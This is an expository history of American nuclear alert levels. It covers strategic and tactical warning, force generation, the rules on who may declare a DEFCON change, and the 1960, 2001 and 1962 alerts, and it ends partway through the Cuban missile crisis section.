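# Raising nuclear alert levels: decisions made on strategic warning, from the first DEFCON alerts to automated warning analysis

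## Kinds of warning and states of nuclear readiness

A nuclear alert is an order that makes a country's nuclear forces readier to survive an attack or to carry one out. It is separate from the order to launch and normally comes much earlier, when nobody yet knows whether an attack is coming. In ordinary times, nuclear-armed states keep only part of their forces ready, an arrangement called the day-to-day posture. In a crisis, crews can load bombs onto more aircraft, more submarines can put to sea, and mobile missile launchers can leave their garages. This work is called force generation, and a force that has finished it is in its generated posture.

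Armed forces usually define a series of alert levels, each with a prepared list of military actions that begin when someone orders that level. The American DEFCON scale (short for defense readiness condition) runs from 5, the lowest readiness, to 1, the highest. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*, the United States has raised the worldwide level on four known occasions since the scale's introduction in 1959: May 1960, October 1962, October 1973 and September 2001. Sensors had not detected a nuclear attack in any of the four cases.

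### Strategic and tactical warning

Alerts are usually based on strategic warning, meaning signs, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia is a clear non-nuclear example. Some of the Soviet units that eventually invaded mobilized and moved to the Czechoslovak border on 7 and 8 May and stayed there. More troops and supplies followed over the summer. For over three months before the invasion on the night of 20 August, Western analysts had good evidence that Moscow might invade but could not reliably tell whether or when it would.

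Tactical warning is sensor detection that an attack is already under way. It arrives with minutes to spare, and it can also be wrong. In January 1995 Russian radar crews picked up an unidentified rocket whose stages, as they separated, gave the impression of several missiles. Blair (1997) recounts that senior officers needed about eight minutes to establish that it was heading far out to sea, which left them only a few minutes before their procedural deadline for responding to a nuclear attack. It was a Norwegian research rocket. (Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, became one of the main writers on how nuclear forces actually operate.)

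The line between strategic and tactical warning is less clear than the definitions suggest. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who wrote a standard handbook on warning, regretted that "strategic warning" had no single accepted meaning. She asked which kind of warning it would have been if somebody had predicted the invasion of Czechoslovakia on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before it began.

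### From first suspicion to launch order

The alert decision sits in the middle of a sequence that could, at its far end, finish with a launch:

1. Analysts notice activity that breaks the normal pattern.
2. They judge whether it points to an attack, and warn the leadership or don't.
3. Leaders or senior commanders decide whether to raise the alert level.
4. Units carry out the actions on the list for that level.
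5. Satellites or radars report missiles in flight.
6. Officers assess the report and put it to the head of government, who decides whether to order a launch.

The first four steps can take months. The last two must be completed within a missile's flight time, which Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, put at 12 to 30 minutes between the United States and Russia. Much of this final stretch follows a prepared script, and Blair described it as "going to war by checklist" in remarks posted as Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007). People deciding whether to raise an alert level usually have more time but much weaker evidence.

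Events need not follow the list in order. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple 2024) criticizes the expectation that warning will progress predictably from strategic to ambiguous to unambiguous. Stages have repeatedly been missing. A crisis can also stop at the fourth step, as every nuclear alert so far has, and in principle it could skip the fifth. *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020) counts a pre-emptive first strike among the American options, and such a strike would rest on strategic warning alone. A New York Review of Books discussion of work by the political scientist Richard Betts describes it as hard to imagine that a group of leaders would calmly choose such a strike.

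Strategic warning also affects how officers interpret sensor data. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack, at one time gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence judgment that an attack was under way. Barrett quotes Blair as saying that in a tense crisis the intelligence reading could already be positive, so a false alarm from one type of sensor would be enough to justify that judgment. The same evidence that leads to an alert could therefore reduce the sensor evidence needed to conclude that an attack was under way.

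### Why mobilization is ambiguous

Warning analysts work partly from lists of indicators, and their work is called indications and warning. In Grabo's usage, an indicator is a step, listed in advance, that an adversary should or may take before war. An indication is evidence that the adversary is taking that step. The lists are long (mobilizing manpower alone can fill a dozen entries). Even a large crisis involves only a fraction of the listed steps, and intelligence services will detect only some of those.

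The bigger difficulty is that nearly every entry has more than one explanation. Suppose a satellite photographs empty garages at a base for mobile missiles. A government about to attack might have sent its launchers out to hide them from retaliation, and a government that feared an attack might have done so to protect them. The launchers could also be out for the annual exercise, or because a leader wanted the other side to see the empty garages and think again. The photograph would look the same in all four cases. A recall of bomber crews from leave is ambiguous in the same way.

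Grabo had some rules of thumb for telling these apart. A buildup of ground troops well beyond what the defense of an area requires is often the best single sign of aggression. Air-defense and civil-defense measures are probably just defensive unless they accompany an offensive buildup, in which case they suggest that the state is preparing for retaliation. Expensive and disruptive steps are stronger evidence than cheap ones, because a leader who only wants to bluff has less expensive ways to do it than calling up half a million reservists. Real alerts also tend to stop routine training, since missile crews can't be at a remote firing range and at their war stations at once, so an unusual lull in training may be a warning sign.

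Gentry and Gordon, two instructors in warning analysis, wrote a replacement for Grabo's handbook because they thought it out of date, according to The Cipher Brief's review, *Strategic Warning Intelligence*. The handbook's rules also suit armies better than nuclear forces, which matters more here than its age. Long-range missiles do not have to be massed at a border. Dispersing launchers or loading bombers improves both a force's chance of surviving an attack and its ability to make one, so analysts often have no buildup beyond defensive need to measure. Grabo granted that a nuclear-armed state could in theory strike after almost no visible preparation, although she thought few analysts still expected an attack without some earlier worsening of relations.

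Deception also makes warning harder. During the summer of 1968, Moscow announced a series of exercises in and around Czechoslovakia. None was a real exercise, but much Western intelligence reporting repeated the cover story. O'Rourke's *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack* describes a similar scenario by Betts, in which Soviet reinforcements enter East Germany to put down a staged revolt and then keep moving west.

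Betts (1982) argued in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks in the mid-twentieth century succeeded mainly because political leaders disbelieved the warnings, not because intelligence services failed to give any. Stalin had plenty of notice of the German invasion of 1941 but held back "provocative" defensive measures, believing that restraint would avert it. In an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts doubted that reorganizing intelligence agencies could solve the problem, because the evidence would stay ambiguous whoever read it.

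This is a serious argument for alerting early, but it draws on cases in which the attack came. Books about surprise attack leave out the leaders who dismissed a warning and were not attacked. Stalin's mistake shows how much harm disbelief can do, but not how often disbelief is right. Nobody has yet launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, so the record for the decisions at issue here consists entirely of warnings that no attack followed.

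### What force generation involves

Bombers take the most work to make ready. Handlers bring the weapons out of storage, ground crews fuel and check the aircraft, and the aircrew collects and studies its target folder. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, used the slang term "cocked" for an aircraft with its bombs, fuel and war orders aboard. During the 1973 alert, an FB-111A pilot at Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire got the call at 1:30 a.m., according to Smithsonian magazine. His target briefing began at 5:30, he received his mission folder at 7, and the bomber was ready at 6:30 that evening, seventeen hours after the call. On Guam, a B-52 crew prepared two aircraft for other crews before standing alert on a third. American bombers left day-to-day alert in 1991, and a commission report discussed by War on the Rocks estimated that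 crews could arm them within 48 hours.

Strategic Air Command (1974), in its official history for that fiscal year, defined a generated aircraft as one in the configuration required by its emergency war order. The generated force was the part of the fleet that was in that configuration and ready for launch. SAC expanded its alert force through "force generation levels", which added aircraft from lettered groups. For example, a wing of fifteen B-52Gs or Hs supplied five "Charlie" sorties, and a wing of thirty B-52Gs supplied ten. The "Foxtrot" group included the remaining aircraft with war missions. SAC also had to generate tankers, because the bombers relied on refueling in the air. The timetable was fixed in advance, but an aircraft that was ready early went on alert immediately.

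All this rested on the rule that longer warning allowed more preparation and so made more aircraft available for the war plan. Proctor (2024), in a monograph on warning, makes the related general point that warning must leave leaders enough time to act on a decision as well as to make it. For a bomber force, acting takes longer than deciding. A commander who waits for better evidence has fewer aircraft ready, so there is always a reason to act on weak signs.

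Crews can take far longer to prepare than aircraft. When SAC planned the return of B-52 units from the war in Southeast Asia, it allowed 12 days from the order to return to the first nuclear alert sortie, half of them for training and certification. It allowed another 33 days to reach the required number of sorties.

Outsiders can see much of this. Convoys leave the weapons storage area, guards surround parked aircraft, and training flights stop. If bombers then scatter to other airfields, outsiders can count them in satellite images or by watching the runway.

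A missile submarine already on patrol needs almost no generation. According to Blair (2007), its missiles can launch once their gyroscopes have spun up and the onboard computer has loaded their data. In 2018 Global Zero, a disarmament group, described American missile submarines as minutes from launch and proposed moving them to 24 to 72 hours. Boats in port need more work, because their crews have to return from leave, finish or cut short maintenance, load stores and sail. That might take days for a boat between patrols, while one with its hull open in dry dock probably won't be ready before the crisis ends. A satellite can photograph the empty pier after a boat sails, but it can observe little after that.

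Silo missiles need even less preparation. American ones are armed, fueled and targeted day to day, and Blair described the launch procedure as a few keystrokes followed by two officers turning their keys together. He was on duty at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana when the 1973 alert arrived. He and his partner checked that the blast doors were shut, opened their safes, and laid the launch keys and authentication card on the console. These steps took minutes and were not visible from outside.

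Road-mobile missiles, which Russia, China and several other states deploy, depend for their protection on leaving their bases. Crews assemble, fit the warheads if these are stored separately, and drive with security and communications vehicles to field sites, where they camouflage the launchers and move them periodically. Protection grows quickly with the hours of warning available. A column averaging 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometers after one hour, and about 11,300 after two. Real roads shrink both figures, but doubling the driving time still multiplies the search area roughly fourfold. However, a column of heavy launchers setting out on a public road is among the easier things for an observer to notice.

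### What an alert is for

The original purpose of alerts was survival. SAC put its first bombers on alert on 1 October 1957, mainly so that they could take off before a pre-emptive attack destroyed them, according to *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* in War on the Rocks. An alert also makes forces readier to strike, by adding weapons and shortening the time between order and launch, and it can send a message to the adversary. The Air Force historian Jerome Martin told Smithsonian magazine that the Korean alert of August 1976 both made forces readier to strike and sent a message. After North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over trimming a tree, American forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3, and hundreds of trucks hauled artillery and ammunition toward the border zone. Planners timed the second attempt to cut the tree so that North Korean radars would fill with American aircraft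 at the same moment.

The purposes conflict, most clearly over concealment. A submarine that leaves port unseen is safer, but its departure sends the adversary no message. If the government announces the sailing, the adversary gets the message, but its navy starts looking for the submarine. An alert meant as a message can also fail because it is kept too quiet. President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces in October 1969, hoping to push Moscow into helping him over Vietnam. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, treat secrecy and signaling as central to that episode, and Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, suggest that Soviet leaders may have found the activity pointless or not credible because the two countries were not in a crisis.

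Steps that help forces survive an attack can also make them less ready. At Pease in 1973, the next protective step would have been to fly some of the bombers to other airfields. One pilot there later wrote that he "was becoming uncomfortable with the odds." He had slept less than two hours in the previous 36, the weather was close to the minimum for flying, and his aircraft was heavier than any he had ever flown.

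An alert level combines several measures, so leaders cannot easily pursue one purpose without the others. On 11 September 2001, according to Blair, officials seized on DEFCON 3 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, which could not help against hijacked airliners.

### How an alert can narrow later choices

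A generated force gives leaders more surviving weapons and more ways to use them. It can also take choices away, first because readiness is hard to sustain. Crews tire, maintenance falls behind and training lapses. If a commander generates every bomber in the same two days, the whole fleet starts to wear down at the same time. A government that alerts early may find its forces past their best when the danger peaks. It must then act, accept the decline, or stand some of them down in the middle of a crisis. Submarines on patrol and missiles in silos suffer much less from this because they are already kept close to full readiness.

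An alert can also loosen control. Nuclear commanders want positive control, the assurance that crews will use the weapons when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that nobody will use them otherwise. Many alert measures strengthen positive control but somewhat weaken negative control. Blair's launch keys normally stayed locked in a safe, but in 1973 they lay on the console throughout the alert, including every change of shift. Bombs were moved from storage to aircraft on open ramps, and field commanders gained some authority to take extra steps on their own. Two-person rules and codes remained, so safeguards were weakened but not removed. Still, any later decision by the leadership depends on more people acting, and more weapons working, as intended.

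A genuine combat alert is a major item on any indicator list, so one government's precaution becomes strategic warning for its adversary. UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) calls this logic circular even in peacetime, since forces are on alert because other forces are. The cycle could speed up in a crisis because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, existing postures already include plans to raise readiness. If the other side disperses its missiles in reply, a quiet settlement and other options may become harder to reach. An alert does not always set off a spiral, though. According to Burr and Kimball, the Soviet Union raised its own alert levels in 1962, but not as high as the American ones, and it did not react in 1973.

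Finally, ending an alert is politically risky, because standing down before the adversary does can look like retreat, at home as well as abroad. The official who ordered the alert also has to explain what has changed, and the evidence seldom helps much. Silence may mean that the danger has passed or that the preparations are complete. Western intelligence became less concerned in early August 1968 because the first days of the month passed without an invasion, even though the Soviet supply buildup was still going on. An alert may also end in stages. The worldwide alert of 1973 ended on 26 October, but the American fleet in the Mediterranean stayed at DEFCON 3 until the middle of November.

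## Who may raise American alert levels: the rules from 1959 on

The United States put nuclear forces on alert several times before it had a common scale of alert levels. In the autumn of 1956, Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal, while Soviet troops were crushing a revolt in Hungary. Washington opposed the invasion, but it also raised the readiness of its strategic and naval forces because officials worried that Moscow might intervene on Egypt's side, as Burr and Kimball recount. Maloney (2026) describes an ambiguous Soviet threat and ambiguous nuclear signaling at a time when there was no DEFCON system or hot line to Moscow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the British prime minister in a letter where Britain would find itself if stronger states attacked it with modern weapons. London was already calling off the invasion, so the letter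 changed nothing, but Khrushchev became convinced that nuclear threats worked.

The United States handled its nuclear forces differently in two crises in the summer of 1958. When President Eisenhower sent Marines to Lebanon, SAC put nuclear forces at home and overseas on alert to deter Soviet intervention. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan a few weeks later, SAC did not stage an alert, but the Navy moved in aircraft carriers armed with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had meanwhile told the military that it could use only conventional weapons at first if fighting broke out.

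Each command also had its own names for states of readiness. According to a declassified NORAD history, the command's middle state, Increased Readiness, had four numbered conditions, and Condition 4 was more urgent than Condition 1. The DEFCON scale runs the other way, with DEFCON 1 the most urgent. NORAD's historians wrote that so many separate directives could have caused great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency.

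Allies also had this trouble. In 1957 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to warn one another of signs of a Soviet attack. Sayle's *The Next War* describes a meeting in June 1958 where officials from the three countries found that they meant different things by "alert". The British had written a paper about alerts, and the Americans pointed out that it must concern intelligence alerts, which put analysts on watch, and not operational alerts, which change what the forces do.

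### One scale for every command

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had been considering a standard set of readiness conditions since 1958. According to Smithsonian magazine, the more immediate cause was a series of communication mix-ups during a joint air-defense exercise called Top Hand. The chiefs approved the new system in memorandum SM-833-59 on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the memorandum's definition of each level. The table paraphrases these definitions and adds the code words for exercises and NORAD's older terms.

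| Level | Exercise term | Posture | NORAD's earlier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, balanced against training, which forces can sustain indefinitely | Normal Readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Closer intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension | Normal Readiness, with increased intelligence watch |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Certain portions of the forces go above normal readiness | Increased Readiness, Conditions 1 and 2 |
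| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum, with some deployments and civil measures | Increased Readiness, Conditions 3 and 4 |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | The highest preparedness to carry out war plans | Maximum Readiness (Air Defense Readiness) |

A separate state called Defense Emergency ranked above these levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* outlines a later arrangement of seven alert conditions, made up of the five DEFCONs and two emergency conditions. The emergency conditions are national reactions to missiles already in the air, so they depend on tactical warning.

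At DEFCON 3, according to The Aviationist, troops lose their leave and return to their units. At DEFCON 2, heavy bombers carry nuclear weapons, and several stay in the air around the clock.

The memorandum defines the levels by posture and sets no standard of evidence for moving from one to the next. Later guides have tried to match each level to a situation, but they disagree. *DEFCON Levels*, a reference page for veterans, pairs DEFCON 2 with possible hostile action, while The Aviationist pairs it with an attack that commanders expect. Whoever declares the level therefore has a good deal of room for judgment.

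### Who can declare a level

According to The Aviationist, the president, the secretary of defense, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of the major commands set DEFCON levels, and different commands can be at different levels. A commander can raise the level for his own forces only. Smithsonian magazine reports at least a dozen alerts since 1959 that covered limited areas, some of which commanders imposed on individual units.

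In October 1962 two commanders used their discretion in opposite ways. General Lauris Norstad held back some of the alert measures in Europe, while General Thomas Power of SAC spoke to his crews about their alert in an uncoded radio message.

Higher up, authority runs through civilians. The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 made the chiefs a staff assisting the secretary of defense, according to an official history (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2000). Under the chiefs' emergency action procedures, the manual for urgent orders to American forces, the chain ran from the president to the secretary and then through the chiefs to the commanders (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1979). The manual used the term "National Command Authorities" for the president and the secretary, or their deputies and successors. *Memorandum from General Taylor to McNamara, December 26* (Taylor, 1962) shows the ordinary procedure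 at the end of the Cuban crisis. Taylor recalled that the secretary, Robert McNamara, had approved reduced readiness levels for the forces committed to Cuba, and passed on the chiefs' advice to reduce them further now that Soviet bombers had left the island.

Under an agreement that took effect in June 1959, American interceptors with nuclear air-to-air weapons could enter Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared Air Defense Readiness or a higher state. A second agreement, in force from 2 October 1959, required the military chiefs of both countries to consult their political authorities and agree before NORAD raised its readiness in periods of international tension, when "factors of overriding political significance" were involved. They also had to agree on whether to announce the increase and in what words. The agreement did not specify who would decide whether such factors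 were involved.

The full rules on who may declare each alert level are still secret. The 1984 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff procedures has a paragraph headed "Authority to Declare", but censors removed all the text under that heading before releasing the document.

### The first use: Paris, May 1960

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2, an American spy plane, and captured its pilot. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris on 16 May with the British and French leaders. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, was in Paris with Eisenhower. Gates later told the Senate, in a statement now among CIA records, that by the night of 15 May the Americans knew roughly what Khrushchev would say the next morning. Gates thought Khrushchev's conditions for taking part showed that he meant to wreck the conference.

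Gates ordered a worldwide alert that night, raising the level from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3. By his own dating, the alert came before the conference had opened, though short accounts can leave the impression that it was a response to Khrushchev's walkout.

Gates's stated reason for the alert was political. He inferred Soviet intentions from a diplomatic text, and the published accounts of his testimony mention no Soviet bombers or troops on the move. He also did not seem to think war likely. *Russia Will Not Risk War* (The Press, 1960) reports that in his testimony on 2 June he doubted Moscow would start a general war by striking allied bases that it suspected of launching spy planes. He still called the alert "prudent" and said he would do the same again in similar circumstances. He told the senators that American forces are always on some degree of alert, so it was merely a matter of moving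 that degree up or down.

Gates's defense makes sense if an alert is a minor burden that guards against an unlikely attack. But it considers little beyond the burden on the military, and the alert also affected the public. A Defense Department spokesman called it a "communications readiness alert" that was not supposed to attract attention, according to The Press' *U.S. Combat Alert* (1960). News of it soon spread widely anyway and made some civilians nervous.

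The official description was incomplete at best. In the British Parliament, Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, was asked why Gates had told senators that the alert was not routine and that a political analysis had prompted it. According to Hansard's *Armed Forces Alert*, Lloyd repeated Eisenhower's explanation that the Americans had been away from their normal command posts and that the president had agreed to a test of military communications. Gates also called the alert a test of military communications, and he took full responsibility for ordering it. The two accounts are consistent if Gates proposed the alert and Eisenhower consented, but they leave unclear how much the president knew about what DEFCON 3 would trigger.

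Canada had a particular claim to be told because of the consultation agreement seven months earlier. The documents that Burr and Kimball cite include a message from the Joint Chiefs to the American army attaché in Ottawa, dated 16 May, the day after Gates gave the order. If the Canadians first learned of the order from that message, they were notified rather than consulted, but officials may also have used other channels.

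Gates also disclosed that a second, similar alert had begun on the night of 1 June and would last several days. Histories rarely mention it. If it also raised the worldwide DEFCON, the usual list of four such alerts is missing one.

### 11 September 2001

Forty-one years later, on September 11, 2001, another secretary of defense raised the worldwide level, this time before the president had approved it. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, Donald Rumsfeld discussed DEFCON 3 that morning with General Richard Myers, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Vice President Dick Cheney asked Rumsfeld to take the question to President George W. Bush first, and the order was briefly put on hold. Rumsfeld considered the matter urgent. He consulted the department's directives, concluded that he had the authority, and let the order go ahead. He briefed Bush at 11:15 a.m. Bush, who was aboard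 Air Force One for much of the day, wrote in his memoirs that he had approved the decision.

This is the clearest public evidence that a secretary can raise the worldwide level alone. It is not conclusive, because Bush approved, so nobody had to settle what would have happened if he had objected.

The order put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. It also triggered continuity-of-government routines, which restricted the movements of the president and vice president, and it shut the blast doors at NORAD's underground complex in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado.

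Washington quickly told Moscow that American forces were going on alert. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, has recalled giving President Vladimir Putin the news by telephone. He answered that he already knew and that Russia had canceled its own exercises. The call removed the obvious danger that Russian officers would see activity at American nuclear bases and assume that an attack was coming. Misunderstanding was also easier to avoid in this case because people around the world had watched the attacks on television and knew that Russia had not made them. The forces returned to DEFCON 4 on 14 September.

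### Authority to alert and authority to launch

Several officials can raise an alert level, but today only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense may put the whole force at DEFCON 3 but has no authority of his own to order a nuclear launch. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs joins the conference that authenticates a launch order and makes sure the president understands the order's implications, but he is not in the chain of command for it.

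This separation was less clear in the early years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* passed on Eisenhower's authorization for certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in defense of the United States and its forces. The authorization applied only when time and circumstances clearly left no chance of a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. The chiefs described it as an emergency measure, needed because an attack might cut communications.

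The wording also changed between later manuals. In the 1979 edition of the emergency procedures, orders to carry out the main nuclear war plan came from the National Command Authorities, a term that covers the secretary as well as the president. In the 1984 edition, those orders come from the president, and under a separate definition the president grants release of the weapons. The older wording may never have given the secretary independent power to order a launch, but it loosely described an authority that belongs to one person.

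In the U.S. Air Force memorandum *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956), whose file number suggests it actually dates from 1958, the service's chief of staff proposed a procedure called "Fail Safe". Bombers on alert would take off on warning but continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction. The takeoff would protect the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. To an adversary's radar operators, however, the first part of such a flight would look much like the start of a real attack.

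### Speed against political control

In that memorandum, the chief of staff complained mainly about speed. He wrote that early warning was marginal, the government had no rapid way to reach a decision, and SAC had no authority to launch its alert force. NORAD made a similar case for Alaska, citing its closeness to the Soviet Union, short reaction time, poor weather and few facilities. In March 1959 it asked the Joint Chiefs to let commanders there scramble interceptors with nuclear weapons once they reached Increased Readiness. The chiefs agreed in late December.

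These are good arguments for deciding in advance what an air-defense commander may do with only minutes to act. They apply less strongly to a worldwide alert on strategic warning. The secretary might save twenty minutes by not telephoning the president. That matters little for a bomber that takes most of a day to prepare, but more for loaded aircraft that need to disperse and mobile launchers that are ready to leave their garages.

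Most of the delay comes from getting people together. Britain and its partners accepted slower cipher equipment for their warning network in 1958 because they knew that assembling officials in each capital took longer than sending the message. Delegation removes that delay, and it helps most when the president is hard to reach, as Bush was in 2001 when he was in the air. Eisenhower was away from his usual command posts in 1960, but Gates was in the same city, so speed is a weak justification for leaving that decision to the secretary.

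The case for presidential control is that an alert is an act of foreign policy, even when it is ordered only for protection. The allies saw this early. A 1957 American intelligence estimate acknowledged that extra reconnaissance flights in a crisis might raise tensions or even provoke a Soviet attack, and that they would probably need policy decisions. According to Sayle, Canadian officials who read this wanted advance notice of provocative operations. They also began to watch SAC's activities closely, since a Soviet reaction to an American move could look like a preparation for war. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) show that by 1959 officials in Ottawa were anxious that SAC's flights with nuclear weapons might set off an East–West war.

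A president can weigh an alert against everything else the government is saying to the adversary, which a theater commander usually cannot do. The president must also explain the alert and decide when to end it. But the record only modestly supports the idea that presidents would order fewer or better alerts. Eisenhower agreed to the 1960 alert, and Bush approved the 2001 alert after the fact. The worldwide alert of October 1973 is harder to judge because President Nixon did not attend the meeting where officials decided on it.

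The arguments are easier to reconcile if the authority depends on the measure. A commander who recalls crews or tightens security at his own bases is taking a limited step that he can reverse. A worldwide change of DEFCON affects forces in every region, and other governments will probably notice it and ask what it means. The reasons for requiring the president's consent, except when nobody can reach him, are much stronger for a worldwide change. The United States and Canada were tentatively moving toward a similar division in 1959, when they let NORAD's commander declare readiness for air defense but required consultation in a political crisis.

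### The rules in 2026

American law has changed the chain of command since the first DEFCON orders. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, it runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then directly to the combatant commanders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises and can relay orders but does not command forces. An alert order issued in the chiefs' name should therefore now rest on a decision by the president or the secretary.

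No published rule appears to reserve the worldwide DEFCON decision to the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) offer commanders guidance in their public doctrine on nuclear operations, but say they do not intend to restrict a joint force commander's authority to organize his force and carry out his mission as he thinks best. This is a general statement about command and should not be read as permission to raise nuclear readiness at will.

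The government does not publish the current alert level. A private website, defconlevel.com, posts its own estimate, which was DEFCON 3 in May 2025 because of the war in Ukraine. That estimate is not evidence that anyone in the government had ordered an alert.

Some very old rules remain secret. When NORAD reviewers answered a declassification request of October 2006, they released most of the command's early histories but held back two pages from the second half of 1958. They explained that those pages described readiness conditions that were "still valid today".

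## The Cuban missile crisis, October to November 1962

American nuclear forces reached DEFCON 2 only once in the Cold War. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 photographed sites in western Cuba where Soviet troops were preparing medium-range nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. His advisers argued for most of a week over air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade, which the government called a quarantine. On the evening of 19 October, according to the Association of Air Force Missileers' *Cuban Crisis Chronology* (2012), two officials wrote a timetable for either a strike or a blockade. It included raising alert levels, with every step timed from "P Hour", when Kennedy would address the nation.

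The planners worried more about how Moscow would respond to a blockade than about a Soviet attack already in preparation. An intelligence estimate of 19 October predicted that a total blockade would "almost certainly" bring strong Soviet pressure somewhere else. Officers advising the Joint Chiefs had concluded on 17 October that Moscow would not start a general war over Cuba, because it could not carry out a successful surprise attack and had no vital interests in the region. Washington also knew when the danger would begin, because it was about to start the confrontation itself.

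### From DEFCON 3 to DEFCON 2 and back

On 22 October General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff and a former head of SAC, sent a list of proposals to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, LeMay proposed keeping some bombers in the air, dispersing other bombers and air-defense forces, declaring DEFCON 3 worldwide, and putting SAC in a "maximum readiness posture" by noon the next day. Taylor wrote "OK" beside every item except the last, which he postponed until the blockade took effect.

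What appears to be this memorandum, also posted by the National Security Archive, gives LeMay's reasons. He called readiness "a clear warning" to the Soviet bloc and expected it to deter any major counteraction. He also wanted the forces to reach DEFCON 3 without "undue public notice", so he was counting on Soviet intelligence to detect the alert even if the American public did not notice it.

SAC began its enlarged airborne alert at 5 p.m. Washington time on 22 October, two hours before Kennedy spoke, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), which counts the nuclear weapons on both sides and draws on SAC's own history. American forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3 at 7 p.m., as the speech began. Kennedy announced the blockade and said that a missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere would bring "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union.

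On 23 October the Joint Chiefs cabled SAC to start generating its forces at 1400 the next day. The cable probably used Greenwich time, which would make that 10 a.m. in Washington. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962), an official's note of that morning's White House staff meeting, supports that reading. It records that all DEFCONs were still at 3 and that SAC would go to DEFCON 2 at 10 a.m. Norris gives the same hour for the order by General Thomas Power, SAC's commander. The blockade took effect at the same time.

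Later accounts disagree about when SAC was at DEFCON 2. Burr writes in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* that SAC reached that level within hours of the speech, but the note from the White House meeting rules this out. The end date is less certain. Smithsonian magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response* puts it shortly before noon on 20 November, while Norris writes that SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and was back at DEFCON 4, its normal level, on 27 November. The enlarged airborne alert ended at 1 a.m. Washington time on the 21st, so SAC may have received the order on one day and completed the change on the next. Burr dates the end of the high alert to 24 November, the day the dispersed bombers finished returning to their bases.

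### Who ordered DEFCON 2

According to Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis 50th Anniversary*, the commanders of SAC and the Air Defense Command outraged Kennedy by declaring DEFCON 2 on their own authority. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with armageddon*, also attributes the step to Power, the SAC commander, but does not call it unauthorized. The documents of 22 to 24 October point to a decision by the Joint Chiefs. LeMay proposed maximum readiness, Taylor set the time, the chiefs sent the order and Power carried it out. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, chaired the meeting where his staff heard about it that morning, and the note of the meeting records no objection.

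Power still had some part in the decision, because the chiefs ordered him to generate his forces and SAC translated "maximum readiness posture" into DEFCON 2. None of these documents shows Kennedy approving the step himself. He may have done so in conversation, or he may have treated it as a military detail of a blockade he had already approved.

The radio message was Power's own idea. About an hour after the order took effect, he spoke to his forces over SAC's alerting network without code, because he thought the Soviets should know how ready SAC was. He told his commanders that SAC was in an advanced state of readiness, asked for "calm judgment during this tense period", and told them to review their plans so that there would be no mistakes or confusion. According to Smithsonian magazine, some historians consider the broadcast a dangerous provocation. Its restrained wording hardly supports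 that charge, but by sending it openly, a field commander decided on his own what the Soviets would hear when American ships were about to meet Soviet ones.

His bomber crews on airborne alert also sent twice the usual number of position reports, to impress Soviet listeners. Dan Zahhos, a B-52 radar navigator, remembered a badly disguised Russian voice trying to disrupt the radio traffic. When Zahhos answered in Russian, the man laughed and said his side was ready too.

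### What generation produced

SAC more than doubled the number of bombers and weapons it had ready.

| Date | Bombers | Ballistic missiles | Weapons | Tankers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 653 | 112 | 1,422 | 358 | Norris |
| 24 October | 1,436 | 145 | about 2,900 | not given | Burr |
| 4 November (peak) | 1,479 | 182 | 2,952 | 1,003 | Norris |

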